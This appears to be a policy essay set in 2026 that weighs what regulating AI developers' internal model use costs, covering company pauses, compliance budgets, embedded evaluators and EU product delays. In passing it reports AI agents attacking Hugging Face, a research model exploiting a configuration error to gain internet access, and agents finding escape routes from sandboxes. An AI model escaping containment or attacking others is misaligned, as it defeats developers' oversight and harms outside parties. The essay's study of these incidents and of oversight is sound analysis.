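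Objectors can fairly cite the directive as an example of what officials do with power over AI models, though defenders can reply that officials issued it without any frontier AI statute. President Trump had scrapped a Biden-era order requiring companies to tell the government whether people could trick their models into ignoring their safeguards. An anonymous source told Axios that an agreed way of grading such weaknesses might have spared Anthropic the export controls. This is one person's guess, but it gets a little support from OpenAI's next model, GPT-5.6, which went on general release after negotiations with the government that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called "very productive". However, those talks may have gone well partly because OpenAI had just seen what happened to Anthropic.

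### OpenAI's pauses in August and September

The July attack by OpenAI's agents that Amodei cites was on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported that OpenAI announced on 18 August that it had slowed down and moved resources to safety. EdexLive's *OpenAI pauses some frontier AI training as model capabilities accelerate* gives the attack as one reason. The other was early evidence that Astra might reach the "Critical" level for hacking ability in OpenAI's own safety rules. OpenAI explicitly linked the decision to in-house work, writing in a post that as models improve, "the risks associated with developing and testing them internally also grow" (quoted in PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas*).

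Smaller training runs and evaluations continued during the slowdown, and OpenAI restarted its largest run on 28 August, according to its post *Path to Astra*. The restrictions on in-house work are harder to date because OpenAI would not tell reporters when the slowdown had begun or when it would end. The Insider's *OpenAI объявила о замедлении разработки ИИ после сбоя в контроле над агентами*, citing the Guardian, says that much of the work on Astra remained suspended in August until it met stricter safeguards.

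There is little sign that the pause reduced OpenAI's revenue. OpenAI launched Astra in early September, and demand was so heavy that it stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan to keep enough capacity for existing ones, according to *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026). The pause may have delayed the launch, but OpenAI was short of computing power and could not have served many more customers in September anyway.

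The September pause was much closer to a legal stop on in-house use. After a research model exploited a configuration error to get limited internet access, OpenAI suspended training and in-house use of its most capable models. It resumed "internal inference" (running the models for its own staff) 11 days later, on 1 October, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents* dates the incident to 2 September, but an 11-day pause ending on 1 October would have started on 20 September.

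Customers could easily have missed the 11-day pause. On 22 September, midway through it, OpenAI unveiled GPT-6 Sol within minutes of Anthropic's release of Claude Opus 5.5, according to Freedom Bunker. The more visible setback came on 28 September, when OpenAI halted the rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra after its own researchers raised safety concerns, as KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* reports. The model's unauthorised behaviour prompted the halt, which would probably have happened even without the pause.

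OpenAI used the 11 days to have teams of agents try to escape from its research environments. They found several ways out, including a flaw in Brotli, a compression tool that much of the web relies on, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). If one of those flaws had led to another escape, OpenAI would probably have had to stop work again, so the net loss may have been less than 11 days.

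Even if all of OpenAI's research stopped during both pauses, the company lost 25 days, or about 12% of a seven-month lead. A loss that small would not show up in capability rankings, because the uncertainty about a single model can span several months of progress.

### Anthropic's wait and its postponed training run

Anthropic has given the fewest details about its delay to in-house use, which is the delay most relevant here. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* reports that the company pushed back the full in-house deployment of a frontier model, but does not say which model or for how long. Amodei wrote that delays in launching models internally and commercially had been "costly", according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. This is an admission by a supporter of regulation that restricting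 in-house use has real drawbacks, though he did not separate them from the drawbacks of late product launches.

The 14-day wait starts when Anthropic finishes training a model that advances the frontier. Staff may use the model for safety and security research as soon as Anthropic has confirmed that it is safe to use in-house, according to Mynavi News (2026). A company that normally spends two weeks on such checks would not be delayed by the wait. The hypothetical developer that finishes a model in March and connects it to its code in April might comply without changing its plans.

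Amodei calls the 14-day wait an experiment and says it may grow longer, according to *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026). Outsiders have no way to see the result. Tech Trenches complains that the essay mentions nobody who checks the 14 days or records which jobs used the new model. Anthropic announced the wait only on 30 November, too late for any effect on its research to appear in 2026.

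The postponed pretraining is a larger interruption. Anthropic moved the start from November to January and may move it again if its safety and security work is not ready. Smaller research projects have continued, and according to UA.News, Amodei says they will make up for some but by no means all of the delay. The net delay is therefore less than six weeks, unless the date slips again.

Anthropic had already moved dozens of technical employees to safety and security, mainly from the teams responsible for reinforcement learning, pretraining and running its models, according to Mathur in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*. More than 100 others are now following them, including several of the most senior people in capabilities research. Pretraining can begin in January whether or not they return, but if they stay in safety and security for a year, the effect on Anthropic's progress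 could easily outlast the six-week delay.

Amodei calls the six-week delay "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Six weeks is nearly half of a three-month gap, but 12% to 23% of the six to 12 months by which he thinks Chinese models trail. His phrase is about Anthropic's position relative to OpenAI and Google, and people who quote it as an estimate of what America would lose to China are misusing it.

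### "Others did not slow"

Some critics doubted that Anthropic had given anything up. One critic quoted by Freedom Bunker thought the company had missed its schedule, presented this as restraint, and then asked for a law to make its competitors wait. Tech Trenches points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see training begin. But Anthropic had already told investors in its October prospectus that it was delaying pretraining by more than a month. A false statement there would carry legal risk, so even Tech Trenches believes there was some delay. The same post notes that Anthropic released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, while the next model's pretraining was on hold.

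Other critics accepted the delay but objected that Google had not joined it. Freedom Bunker reports that Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, and that Google says the last, Gemini 4 Neon, ranks first on an index of coding agents. Constantin notes that, the day before Amodei's essay appeared, Google DeepMind credited self-improvement for Gemini's leap. In August, PYMNTS had similarly contrasted OpenAI, which was slowing down, with Meta, which was speeding up.

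OpenAI responded on the day of the essay. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Altman and Greg Brockman proposed limits on how far AI should surpass human intelligence. But Tech Trenches found no number, timetable or enforcement body in their proposal. Altman had told staff in September that he hoped to slow down jointly with other companies and that some might refuse, according to am730's *OpenAI據報擬放慢研發AI 阿特曼冀業界跟隨* (2026).

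The critics are right that some domestic rivals kept going, but that does not show that those rivals gained because Anthropic waited. A frontier model takes months to build, and Google had probably done most of the work on all four Gemini models before Anthropic's November training date. Any gain to rivals from the postponement should appear in 2027, when Anthropic's next model comes out later than it otherwise would have.

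The comparison with China has the same timing problem. Freedom Bunker says that Chinese laboratories released new flagship models nearly every month in 2026, and that Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, released on 4 November, came within 0.6 points of GPT-6 Astra on the Respan index. If Chinese releases came at that rate all year, they did not speed up noticeably when the Americans paused. Kimi K3.1 Pro appeared just as Anthropic's postponement was beginning, so the postponement cannot have caused it. OpenAI's pauses might have contributed, but 25 days is too short for any effect to be detectable. The comparison also leaves out unreleased American models, which Freedom Bunker reports are far more capable than anything on sale.

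Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* concluded in September that the West could pace AI development without losing its lead, because China was too far behind. That may be right, but the pauses were too short to test it. They did produce some evidence that China did not intend to slow down in return. The Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, described Amodei's first essay as an attempt to curb China's AI development.

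### Shares and staff

Anthropic's share price rose by about 8% in early trading on 30 November, to $98.85, according to The Straits Times, which suggests investors did not expect the six-week delay to badly damage the company. This is weak evidence, because, according to Tech Trenches, an index provider was adding Anthropic to its global indexes that day, which forces some funds to buy the shares. The price had also fallen below the $83 at which Anthropic listed only a week earlier. The earlier delays did not stop Anthropic from growing either. By July it had taken market share from OpenAI during the year, according to Prospect, despite holding Mythos back for four months, though it might have taken more without the delay.

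The best-known resignation of the autumn contradicted what objectors would expect. Jacob Coxon, who had spent three years on pretraining research at OpenAI and then Anthropic, left Anthropic on 9 September. In a post reproduced by am730, he said he left because he thought both companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence". Amodei also says many recruits chose Anthropic because of some responsible practice. One resignation and a chief executive's account of his own recruiting cannot establish that caution attracts researchers overall. People who leave because their work has become slow and frustrating also have less reason to announce it.

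### Ground lost to Google and ground lost to China

The companies chose when to pause and for how long, so they could wait until they had other models ready to sell or needed to repair their security anyway. A legal rule would not always allow that. Zvi Mowshowitz writes on thezvi that events have sometimes forced Anthropic's decisions in ways that are not obvious, so a decision that looks voluntary may not be. We also can't observe how OpenAI or Anthropic would have done in 2026 without the pauses. Google kept working, but it differs from both in too many ways to serve as a control group.

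A law could also reduce the US lead when a pause at one company would not, because the lead depends on the best American model, whichever company made it. For example, if Anthropic and Google were level and the best Chinese developer were 213 days behind both, a pause at Anthropic alone would not reduce the lead, since Google could continue at its usual pace. A law that slowed both companies would reduce it if the Chinese developer didn't slow down too.

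| Who loses 42 days | Anthropic relative to Google | US lead over China |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | Level | 213 days |
| Anthropic only | 42 days behind | 213 days |
| Anthropic and Google | Level | 171 days |

The events of 2026 look most like the middle row, and a federal law would produce the last one. Defenders of regulation can fully answer the complaint that Anthropic loses ground to Google, because the law would bind both companies. They can't answer the complaint about China in the same way. When Anthropic waits alone, Google's progress keeps the American frontier moving, and a law that covered every American developer would remove that protection. It is therefore less reassuring than it first appears that China did not visibly catch up during the voluntary pauses.

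The middle row also assumes that Anthropic and Google were level. If Anthropic had been 60 days ahead, its six-week pause alone would have cut the US lead by 42 days, because Google would have been too far behind to take over. The effect of a voluntary pause on the US lead therefore depends on which company pauses, and the companies best placed to know whether they are ahead keep their strongest models in-house.

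## What compliance costs in money and time

The pauses of 2026 stopped research outright, but most of the duties now in law consist mainly of writing and filing documents. Supporters answer both objections by saying that this work costs little. The Secure AI Project, which co-sponsored California's SB 53, told legislators that the bill's requirements were "minimal compared to what companies are already voluntarily doing", according to the California Office of Senate Floor Analyses (2025). But opponents of New York's RAISE Act warned lawmakers in a letter, R Street Institute's *Coalition Urges New York Lawmakers to Avoid Heavy-Handed AI Mandates*, that the law could divert critical resources from research to compliance.

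If the supporters are right, light oversight barely slows a developer down and gives it almost nothing to escape by moving abroad.

### The work behind each duty

The table lists what a developer must do under each level of oversight. The staffing numbers are invented for a hypothetical developer that finishes a model every six weeks, or about nine a year, and hosts four teams of six evaluators. Anthropic finished models at that rate in mid-2026.

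| Duty | Weight of oversight | What determines the workload | Full-time staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write and update a safety framework | Light | Number of versions and of laws | 3 |
| Assess risk when training starts and when in-house use starts | Light | 18 assessments a year, each taking five people a month | 7.5 |
| Detect and report incidents | Light | Two people on duty at all hours | 10 |
| Run a whistleblower channel and get legal advice | Light | Size of the company | 4 |
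| Host outside evaluators | Embedded evaluators | 24 evaluators, each taking a third of an employee's time | 8 |
| Prepare for a yearly audit | Outside audit | Number of promises to check | 4 |
| Wait before using a new model in research | Waiting period | Length of the wait and usefulness of the model | None, but research slows |
| Obey an order to stop | Blocking power | How often officials use the power | None until an order comes |

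Light oversight takes 24.5 staff in this example, and evaluators and audits bring the total to 36.5. Regulation would add fewer than that, because any frontier developer already has security staff on call, and several developers published safety frameworks before a law required one.

Companies do not always reuse their existing documents. As thezvi points out, Anthropic wrote a separate compliance framework for SB 53 and kept its own Responsible Scaling Policy alongside it. California can penalise a company for breaking the framework it files, so a company has a reason to file a narrower document that is easier to follow. The duplication costs little, but it suggests that compliance can be cheap because a law adds paperwork without changing how a company handles risk.

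A more thorough system would need more people. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) recommends that developers test models for covert pursuit of unintended goals before using them in-house, write a detailed safety document for each one, and sort employees into tiers of access. Inside each company, a new board would oversee decisions on in-house use, and a new team would monitor what happens afterwards. No law requires the full set of measures.

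### Published estimates

The California Assembly Committee on Appropriations (2025) reported in August that the state's Department of Justice estimated it would spend about $1.1 million on SB 53 in the first year and $2 million a year after that. The money would pay for eight staff and some consultants to review incident reports, investigate and enforce the law. The department said it could not do this work without new funding. A further $2.5 million was for planning a public computing cluster, which is unrelated to oversight.

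The committee did not estimate what developers would spend. Its figures were also for an earlier draft, which would have required developers to hire outside auditors every year from 2030 and send incident reports to the attorney general. The legislature later dropped the audits and had the reports go to the Office of Emergency Services instead, but the Senate's September analysis repeated the August numbers. Encode (2025), another co-sponsor, wrote that the benefits of avoiding a catastrophe greatly outweighed the bill's cost, but that passage was about the state's spending.

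If eight officials can handle the filings of every American frontier developer, those filings cannot be very long or very frequent. Preparing a report takes more people than reading it, so the developers together will need more than eight staff, but probably not hundreds of times as many.

European figures for the AI Act do cover companies, and opponents of the law often cite one of them. In 2021 the think tank CEPS and two consultancies, ICF and Wavestone, studied the costs for the European Commission. They broke the proposed requirements into tasks and priced the hours each would take. For a typical high-risk AI system costing €170,000 to develop, such as software that screens job applicants, they estimated that compliance would add about €29,000, or 17%. A company with no quality management system would also have to set one up, for €193,000 to €330,000.

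The Commission's own impact assessment, published with the April 2021 proposal, put the supplier's cost at only €6,000 to €7,000 for the same system, or about 4%, plus €3,000 to €7,500 for checking that the system complied. It allowed for work that companies would have done anyway, and counted human oversight as a cost for the system's users. That July the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank critical of the proposal, estimated that the Act would cost the European economy €31 billion over five years and cut AI investment by almost 20%. CEPS replied that 17% was the maximum, for companies that had taken none of the required measures, and that it applied only to high-risk systems, which the Commission expected to be 5% to 15% of the total.

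CEPS had the stronger argument, but neither side estimated what regulating in-house use would cost. The estimates cover products, and all of them appeared before the European institutions added duties on general-purpose models. The 17 per cent figure also can't sensibly be applied to in-house use. Seventeen per cent of Anthropic's yearly computing bill would be about $3 billion, enough to make moving abroad attractive, but a thousandfold rise in spending on chips does not make documenting a training run a thousand times more expensive.

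Almost no prices for embedded evaluation have been published. Anthropic chose Faculty, an AI business owned by the consultancy Accenture, as its first embedded evaluator and will pay it directly, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in AI safety over five years, or at least $200 million a year on average, but that covers far more than evaluation. Anthropic is also discussing pilots with nonprofits that would use their own funding, so it would pay only for hosting them.

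### Fifty people at $1 million each

There is no published total, so this is a rough estimate. If a developer employs 50 people full-time on compliance, somewhat more than the 36.5 in the table, and each costs $1 million a year in pay, shares and overheads, the total is $50 million a year. *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, by thezvi, puts Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 at $16.8 billion. That is about $67 billion a year. Rounding this down to $65 billion, compliance would cost 0.08% of revenue.

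| Developer | Staff | Cost per person | Outside fees | Yearly total | Share of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $65bn revenue, light duties only | 25 | $1m | None | $25m | 0.04% |
| $65bn, main example | 50 | $1m | None | $50m | 0.08% |
| $65bn, very expensive staff | 50 | $3m | None | $150m | 0.23% |
| $65bn, heavy auditing | 200 | $1m | $100m | $300m | 0.46% |
| $500m, light duties, cheaper staff | 10 | $0.4m | None | $4m | 0.8% |
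| $500m, light duties | 10 | $1m | None | $10m | 2% |
| $500m, same team as the large developer | 50 | $1m | None | $50m | 10% |

The $100 million figure for outside fees is deliberately high. The largest American technology companies pay tens of millions of dollars a year to have their accounts audited.

Comparing compliance costs with revenue may understate the burden, because a company can have high revenue and no profit. Anthropic made an operating loss of $693 million in the first half of 2026, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO prospectus*. Half a year of compliance, at $25 million, would have increased that loss by about 4%. The company spent $8.95 billion on computing and infrastructure in the same six months, according to The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues*. That is $49 million a day, so a year of compliance would cost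 about as much as one day of computing and infrastructure.

The large developer's totals are all far below the $530 million a year at which moving only the restricted experiments paid off in the earlier relocation example. For the smaller developer, avoiding $10 million a year for five years is worth about $38 million today, so a move that cost more than that would lose money. On direct spending, the reply that light oversight is cheap is strong for a company the size of Anthropic. It is weaker for a company with $500 million in revenue, which spends 2% of that revenue on light duties, about 50 times the large developer's share.

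The competitive-disadvantage objection depends more on how many of the 50 compliance staff would otherwise be doing research. Lawyers, auditors and security staff wouldn't be, but people who can judge whether a model is deceiving its engineers come from the same small pool as people who train models. A developer that moved 50 of its 1,000 researchers to compliance would lose 5% of a year's progress, or 18 days, if progress is proportional to the number of researchers. If chips are also a bottleneck and progress rises only with the square root of the number of researchers, it would lose about nine days. By comparison, it would lose 25 days a year if it had to wait 75 days to use each of two new models that speed up research by 20%.

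So an assessment regime staffed entirely by researchers could cause much of the delay that a waiting period would, even though it costs almost nothing. If 12 of the 50 staff are technical researchers, which is a more realistic guess, the developer loses two to four days.

Such a number looks small beside Anthropic's recent choices. The company is voluntarily moving well over 100 technical employees to safety and security, and Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) reports that the company now requires its most sensitive training to run on computing clusters with tightly restricted access. A law requiring the same measures would add nothing to Anthropic's costs, but it would raise those of a rival that had not taken them.

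### Secrets, evaluators and the cost of being watched

Objectors can accept all of this and still say that their concern is secrecy rather than salaries. To judge a developer's precautions, evaluators must see how it trains its models, and those methods are what it most wants to keep from rivals.

In October 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI worried that embedded evaluators might take proprietary information to competitors, according to people who spoke to Reuters for *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*. The companies discussed having employees watch the evaluators work, and barring an evaluator embedded at one laboratory from working at another at the same time. A full-time escort for each of four teams would add four people to the payroll, and the ban would make experienced evaluators scarcer. The same people said the companies also sought strict control over what evaluators could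 publish. Anthropic disputed that this described all its talks, and OpenAI said it did not want approval rights over full reports.

The agreements that followed differ a good deal. Anthropic gave six METR researchers company laptops, office space and access to internal tools, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. Anthropic gave up its right to block METR's publications and can ask METR to remove only certain kinds of information, including customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture.

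OpenAI signed agreements on 16 November with four assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo is sending a team of six for four months, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. That is two person-years of work, worth perhaps $2 million at the rate used above. Apollo may not publish what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. Someone at OpenAI must therefore check and sign such statements, which could take more of the company's time than the interviews. Mowshowitz welcomes the pilot but says it falls short of the employee-level access that Altman had promised, and he thinks the companies find the arrangement expensive and annoying.

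How much secrecy limits outside review seems to depend on what is being reviewed. For the *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), METR studied the risk that AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI would act against their developers' wishes. The companies gave METR access to their most capable in-house models, including the models' raw reasoning. METR said that, except where the report noted otherwise, they had not redacted anything important to its conclusions. But when METR later reviewed Anthropic's research speed, Anthropic redacted most of the best evidence. Details of how a developer speeds up its research are trade secrets, while logs of a misbehaving agent usually are not. Companies should therefore find it easier to accept rules that require disclosure about misbehaviour than rules that require disclosure about research speed, although the second kind bears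 more directly on the danger of AI that builds its own successors.

The Reuters report documents fear of leaks. That fear is reasonable, but a leak would affect the US lead only if it reached a Chinese developer, and it would more likely benefit an American rival. Evaluators are also a small addition to the thousands of employees who already know the same secrets and sometimes change jobs.

### Management attention and legal uncertainty

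Nobody has measured how much of senior managers' time oversight takes, but the expense cannot be large. Seven executives who each spent half a day on each of nine models a year would spend about 32 working days in total. Scheduling delays could matter more than the meetings themselves. If a new model that would speed up research by 20% had to wait a week for the board that Stix and colleagues propose, the developer would lose a little over a day of progress each time.

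Deadlines create a different problem, because a company may have to report an incident before it understands what happened. New York allows 72 hours. BurgherGray's *New York's RAISE Act* (2026), a law firm's critique from January, before the state amended the act, found no apparent protection for a company that reports early in good faith and later corrects itself. Governor Hochul's signing memo let developers describe the limits of their knowledge when someone else had modified the model, but this does not help when an incident is hard to diagnose. A cautious company might have lawyers review every early report, which would slow down the engineers trying to fix the problem.

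The fines give a company little reason for such caution. A first violation costs at most $1 million, the same as one employee in the example above. But BurgherGray notes that courts could also issue injunctions, and an order to do or stop doing something might cost a developer far more than the fine.

Vague standards add to the uncertainty. Reason Foundation's *New York's RAISE Act expands executive power over AI* objected that the original bill let the attorney general decide what counted as an "unreasonable risk". A developer planning its next model could not have known in advance whether the state would object. The amended act is mostly about disclosure. Kwon and Casper find that both states' laws are still vague, since they never define "extensive" in-house use, but this is less of a burden. A developer that wants to be safe can assess its model a month early, which mainly takes five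 people's time.

### Fifty states, and rules that grow

The coalition that wrote to New York's lawmakers also complained that the act would in effect let one state regulate AI developers across the country, and that it could conflict with other laws. A true conflict, where obeying one law means breaking another, would be very expensive. The differences between California's and New York's laws are milder. A developer that reports every incident by New York's deadline will usually meet California's too, except when lives are in immediate danger.

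Morrison Foerster thinks New York's amendments may make it easier to comply with both states' laws, but laws in more states could still add work. If ten more states passed similar laws and each law required two extra employees, a developer would pay $20 million a year. That is 0.03% of $65 billion but 4% of $500 million, so a federal law that overrode the state laws would matter more to the smaller company.

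Both states eased their laws, which counts somewhat against the fear that light rules grow heavier. In California, the easing was part of a longer retreat. The legislature first passed a heavier bill, SB 1047, which would have created a state board and required testing and reporting before a company could train a covered model. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024, and SB 53 replaced it. According to a CalMatters transcript, Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, told fellow legislators that the late changes to the bill also simplified the disclosures and removed the attorney general's power to issue regulations.

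The proposals of the industry's best-known supporter of regulation have moved the other way. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, from June 2026, goes beyond California and New York law. It would require developers to publish a risk report at least every six months and hire an evaluator with no financial ties to them, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei’s new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*. Amodei wrote then that even more aggressive regulation might be needed if AI became more of a threat, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). In November he proposed the 60-to-90-day wait.

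Anthropic's plans are still only proposals. But the state bills shrank before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, and the attack may have changed the politics of AI.

### Who has to comply

A fixed cost is a greater burden for a small company. This lends some support to the charge of regulatory capture, since $50 million a year is a minor expense for a large developer but a significant one for a new competitor.

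Legislators can limit compliance costs as a share of revenue by exempting smaller companies. If complying costs $10 million a year and the law applies only to companies with revenue above $500 million, no company pays more than 2% of its revenue. To cap the share at 0.5%, the threshold would have to be $2 billion. A company just above the threshold would still pay far more than one just below it, but frontier developers tend to grow past that range quickly. Anthropic's revenue was $386 million in 2024 and $4.59 billion in 2025, so it would have been very unlikely to hold its revenue below $500 million to save $10 million.

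Ball and Ramakrishnan propose a law that covers companies rather than models. Its threshold could be based on a company's yearly spending on AI research or computing. Their example of a model-based threshold is SB 1047, which originally covered any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. As computing gets cheaper, more companies can afford to train such a model. If the price halved every two years, a training run that costs $100 million today would cost $25 million in four years and might be within reach of companies nobody had meant to regulate. California's legislators tried to fix this by adding a minimum training cost of $100 million. A threshold based on company spending avoids the problem, and Ball and Ramakrishnan expect the frontier to consist of five to ten American companies. They also think that rules on the uses of AI can burden developers as much as rules on models do,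 because compliance costs put customers off. A rule on in-house use doesn't have this effect, because the developer is using the model itself.

Most of the duties in California and New York depend on revenue, so a company that spent $2 billion on research and sold nothing would escape them. A threshold based on spending would cover that company, and a compliance cost of $10 million would be only 0.5% of its research spending.

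### IFP's test of low cost

*23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, by Fist, Khan and colleagues at the Institute for Progress, proposes five conditions for preparatory measures taken before anyone knows how dangerous automated AI research will be. A measure should have low costs or clear benefits even if such research and its risks turn out to be unlikely. It should target only work that could lead to serious and irreversible harm, and should slow the spread of existing AI as little as possible. It should not systematically disadvantage more cautious laboratories and countries, or create a regulator that others are likely to misuse.

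Light oversight would be inexpensive. If ten American developers each spent $50 million a year, the industry would pay $500 million, which is less than Anthropic spends on computing in two weeks, and would lose no more than that if the danger never came. Fist and colleagues therefore want Congress to require companies to disclose how they manage the risks of automated research, along with incident reports and whistleblower protections. They would also like companies to publish more about how AI progress works, but they oppose requiring this by law and accept that some breakthroughs unknown abroad should stay private. They think most of the commercial and geopolitical concerns are manageable, because leading developers in both the United States and China probably already understand the general technical trends.

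Under the same test, a waiting period barely delays developers if new models are of little help to researchers. A 75-day wait for a model that speeds up research by 2% delays a developer by a day and a half. The delay is long only if AI speeds up research a lot, and wasteful only if it does so safely. Fist and colleagues are unsure whether the benefits of slowing down would outweigh the harm. A wait that bound only American developers would also fail their condition about cautious countries, which is another form of the competitive-disadvantage objection.

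## Products withheld from regulated markets

A company may avoid a rule even when complying would cost little. In Europe, AI companies have often done so by geofencing, which means withholding or limiting a product in particular countries. In October, Marketplace's *Regulating the tech sector in the AI era* (2026) reported that Apple's revamped Siri, Meta's assistant Muse and OpenAI's assistant dots had launched in the United States but largely not in the European Union. Objectors can cite such cases as evidence that AI companies avoid places with strict rules.

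### How often it happens

The fullest count is *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK*, by the research organisation GovAI, which covers 375 language model releases by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between June 2018 and May 2026. The companies delayed or withheld 11% of these releases in the EU and 7% in the UK, compared with the United States.

The researchers found 68 delays and non-releases, apparently counting the two markets separately. They tentatively attribute 56 mainly to regulation and nine mainly to other problems, such as a shortage of computing power or missing language support. They relied on public sources, and a company that publicly blames a regulator may have undisclosed commercial reasons.

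The table adds some assistants and product features to the models in that count.

| Product | Where | Rule blamed | Delay after US launch | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Italy | Privacy law | Four-week interruption in 2023 | Returned with new privacy controls |
| Google's Bard | EU | Privacy law | Nearly four months | Launched July 2023 |
| Claude 3 Opus, web app | EU | Unclear | 71 days | Launched May 2024 |
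| Google's AI Overviews | EU | Privacy, competition and AI law | About ten months | Launched in some countries, March 2025 |
| Meta's assistant in WhatsApp and Instagram | EU | Privacy law | About 18 months | Launched March 2025 |
| Meta's Llama 4 | EU | EU rules in general | No EU release at launch | Withheld in April 2025 |
| Apple Intelligence on iPhones | EU | Competition law | About five months | Launched spring 2025 |
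| Live Translation on AirPods | EU | Competition law | About three months | Launched December 2025 |
| iPhone Mirroring | EU | Competition law | Over two years so far | Still missing in November 2026 |
| Siri AI on iPhones and iPads | EU | Competition law | Since September 2026 | Still missing, no date |
| Meta's Muse, OpenAI's dots | EU | Several | Since autumn 2026 | Largely missing in October 2026 |

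### Privacy law

The GovAI study finds that data protection law has been the main barrier, especially where companies train models on personal data. Products that handle images, audio or live video seem to have had more trouble than text products. Meta, whose social networks hold a great deal of personal data and media, delayed or withheld about 26% of its releases in the EU, the highest share of the four companies. Digitpatrox's *EU AI Rules Delay Tech Rollouts* describes Meta's two best-known cases, Llama 4 and its delayed chatbots.

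OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy for four weeks after an order from the country's data protection authority. Once the company knew what the regulator wanted, it chose to comply and restored the service after explaining its use of data more fully, asking users to confirm their age and giving people a way to object to training on their data.

Google's release of Bard shows that delays depend on the regulator as well as the law. Google offered Bard in the UK from March 2023 but held it back from the EU until July, after Ireland's data protection regulator asked for more information. The UK had kept most of the EU's privacy law after Brexit. The GovAI researchers think the EU's higher rate of delays probably reflects tougher enforcement and slower guidance on how the law applied to language models. If so, the California and New York laws could cause more hesitation by leaving "extensive" in-house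 use undefined than by the duties they impose.

A geofence can also be narrow. Anthropic withheld the Claude 3 Opus web app from the EU for 71 days, when the model ranked as the best available, but European companies could build products on the model through Anthropic's API from the first day.

### Competition law and the Siri dispute

The EU's Digital Markets Act is a competition law that requires the largest technology platforms to open parts of their products to rivals. Apple blamed the law for delays to Live Translation, iPhone Mirroring and two location features in Maps in *The Digital Markets Act’s impacts on EU users* (2025). Apple said it could not lawfully offer such features to its own users until they also worked on other companies' products.

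In June 2026, Apple said in *Due to DMA, Siri AI delayed in EU for iOS 27* that it was delaying the assistant because the EU's Digital Markets Act (DMA) would force it to give any virtual assistant direct access to users' private data, and control over their other apps, as soon as Siri AI launched. Apple had proposed launching Siri AI in the EU and phasing in, over 18 months, an intermediary program through which rival assistants could work safely, but the European Commission refused.

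The Commission's spokesman, Thomas Regnier, replied that the decision was "Apple's and Apple's only", according to PYMNTS's *EU Rejects Apple’s Claims Over Siri AI Delay in Europe*. He said that nothing in the DMA prevented a launch, and that Apple had asked for an exemption of at least 18 months. The two accounts can be reconciled, because the law allows Siri AI only if rivals get comparable access, and Apple would rather not launch than meet that condition now.

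Apple offers Siri AI on Macs in the EU, which is evidence that the DMA is the main obstacle to offering it on iPhones and iPads there. The DMA's platform duties cover the operating systems of the iPhone and iPad but not the Mac's, while European privacy law and the AI Act apply on all three. If privacy law were the main obstacle, Apple would have had to keep Siri AI off the Mac too. According to Engadget's *Siri AI for iPhones and iPads will be delayed indefinitely*, the assistant is also unavailable in China. The DMA does not apply there, so it is not the only reason Apple withholds the assistant.

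By November, Apple was describing its work with the EU as constructive, according to Clubic's *Siri AI va pouvoir agir dans toutes vos applications*. But Fakti.bg's *Apple includes news media in Siri AI responses* reports that it still had no date for European iPhones and iPads. *Siri AI auf Apple TV* reports that iPhone Mirroring was also still missing that month.

### Has the AI Act delayed anything?

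Of the three areas of law that companies blame for delays, AI law is the closest to the rules proposed for in-house use and has the weakest link to delays. The GovAI researchers found no strong evidence that the AI Act had held up a release. But their data cover only the first ten months of the Act's duties on general-purpose models and end before August 2026, when the Commission could begin enforcing them.

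They also found that delays had become rarer. In the first five months of 2026, no company withheld or delayed a publicly released model in the EU or UK, though some models that only selected organisations could use were withheld or delayed there. They suggest that American national security policy, which led Anthropic to withdraw Fable and Mythos that June, may now limit European access more than European regulation does.

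Most of the products missing in autumn 2026 are assistants that act on a user's behalf, which a count of model releases might not include. Marketplace mentions data protection, interoperability and AI rules together as background to their absence, so its coverage doesn't establish whether the AI Act kept out Muse or dots.

### Language, capacity and bargaining

Euronews (2025) reported that big technology products typically reached the EU three to five months after the United States, and that regulation was a growing cause but not the only one. The delays for Bard and Apple Intelligence both fall within that range, so some of each delay might have happened without regulation.

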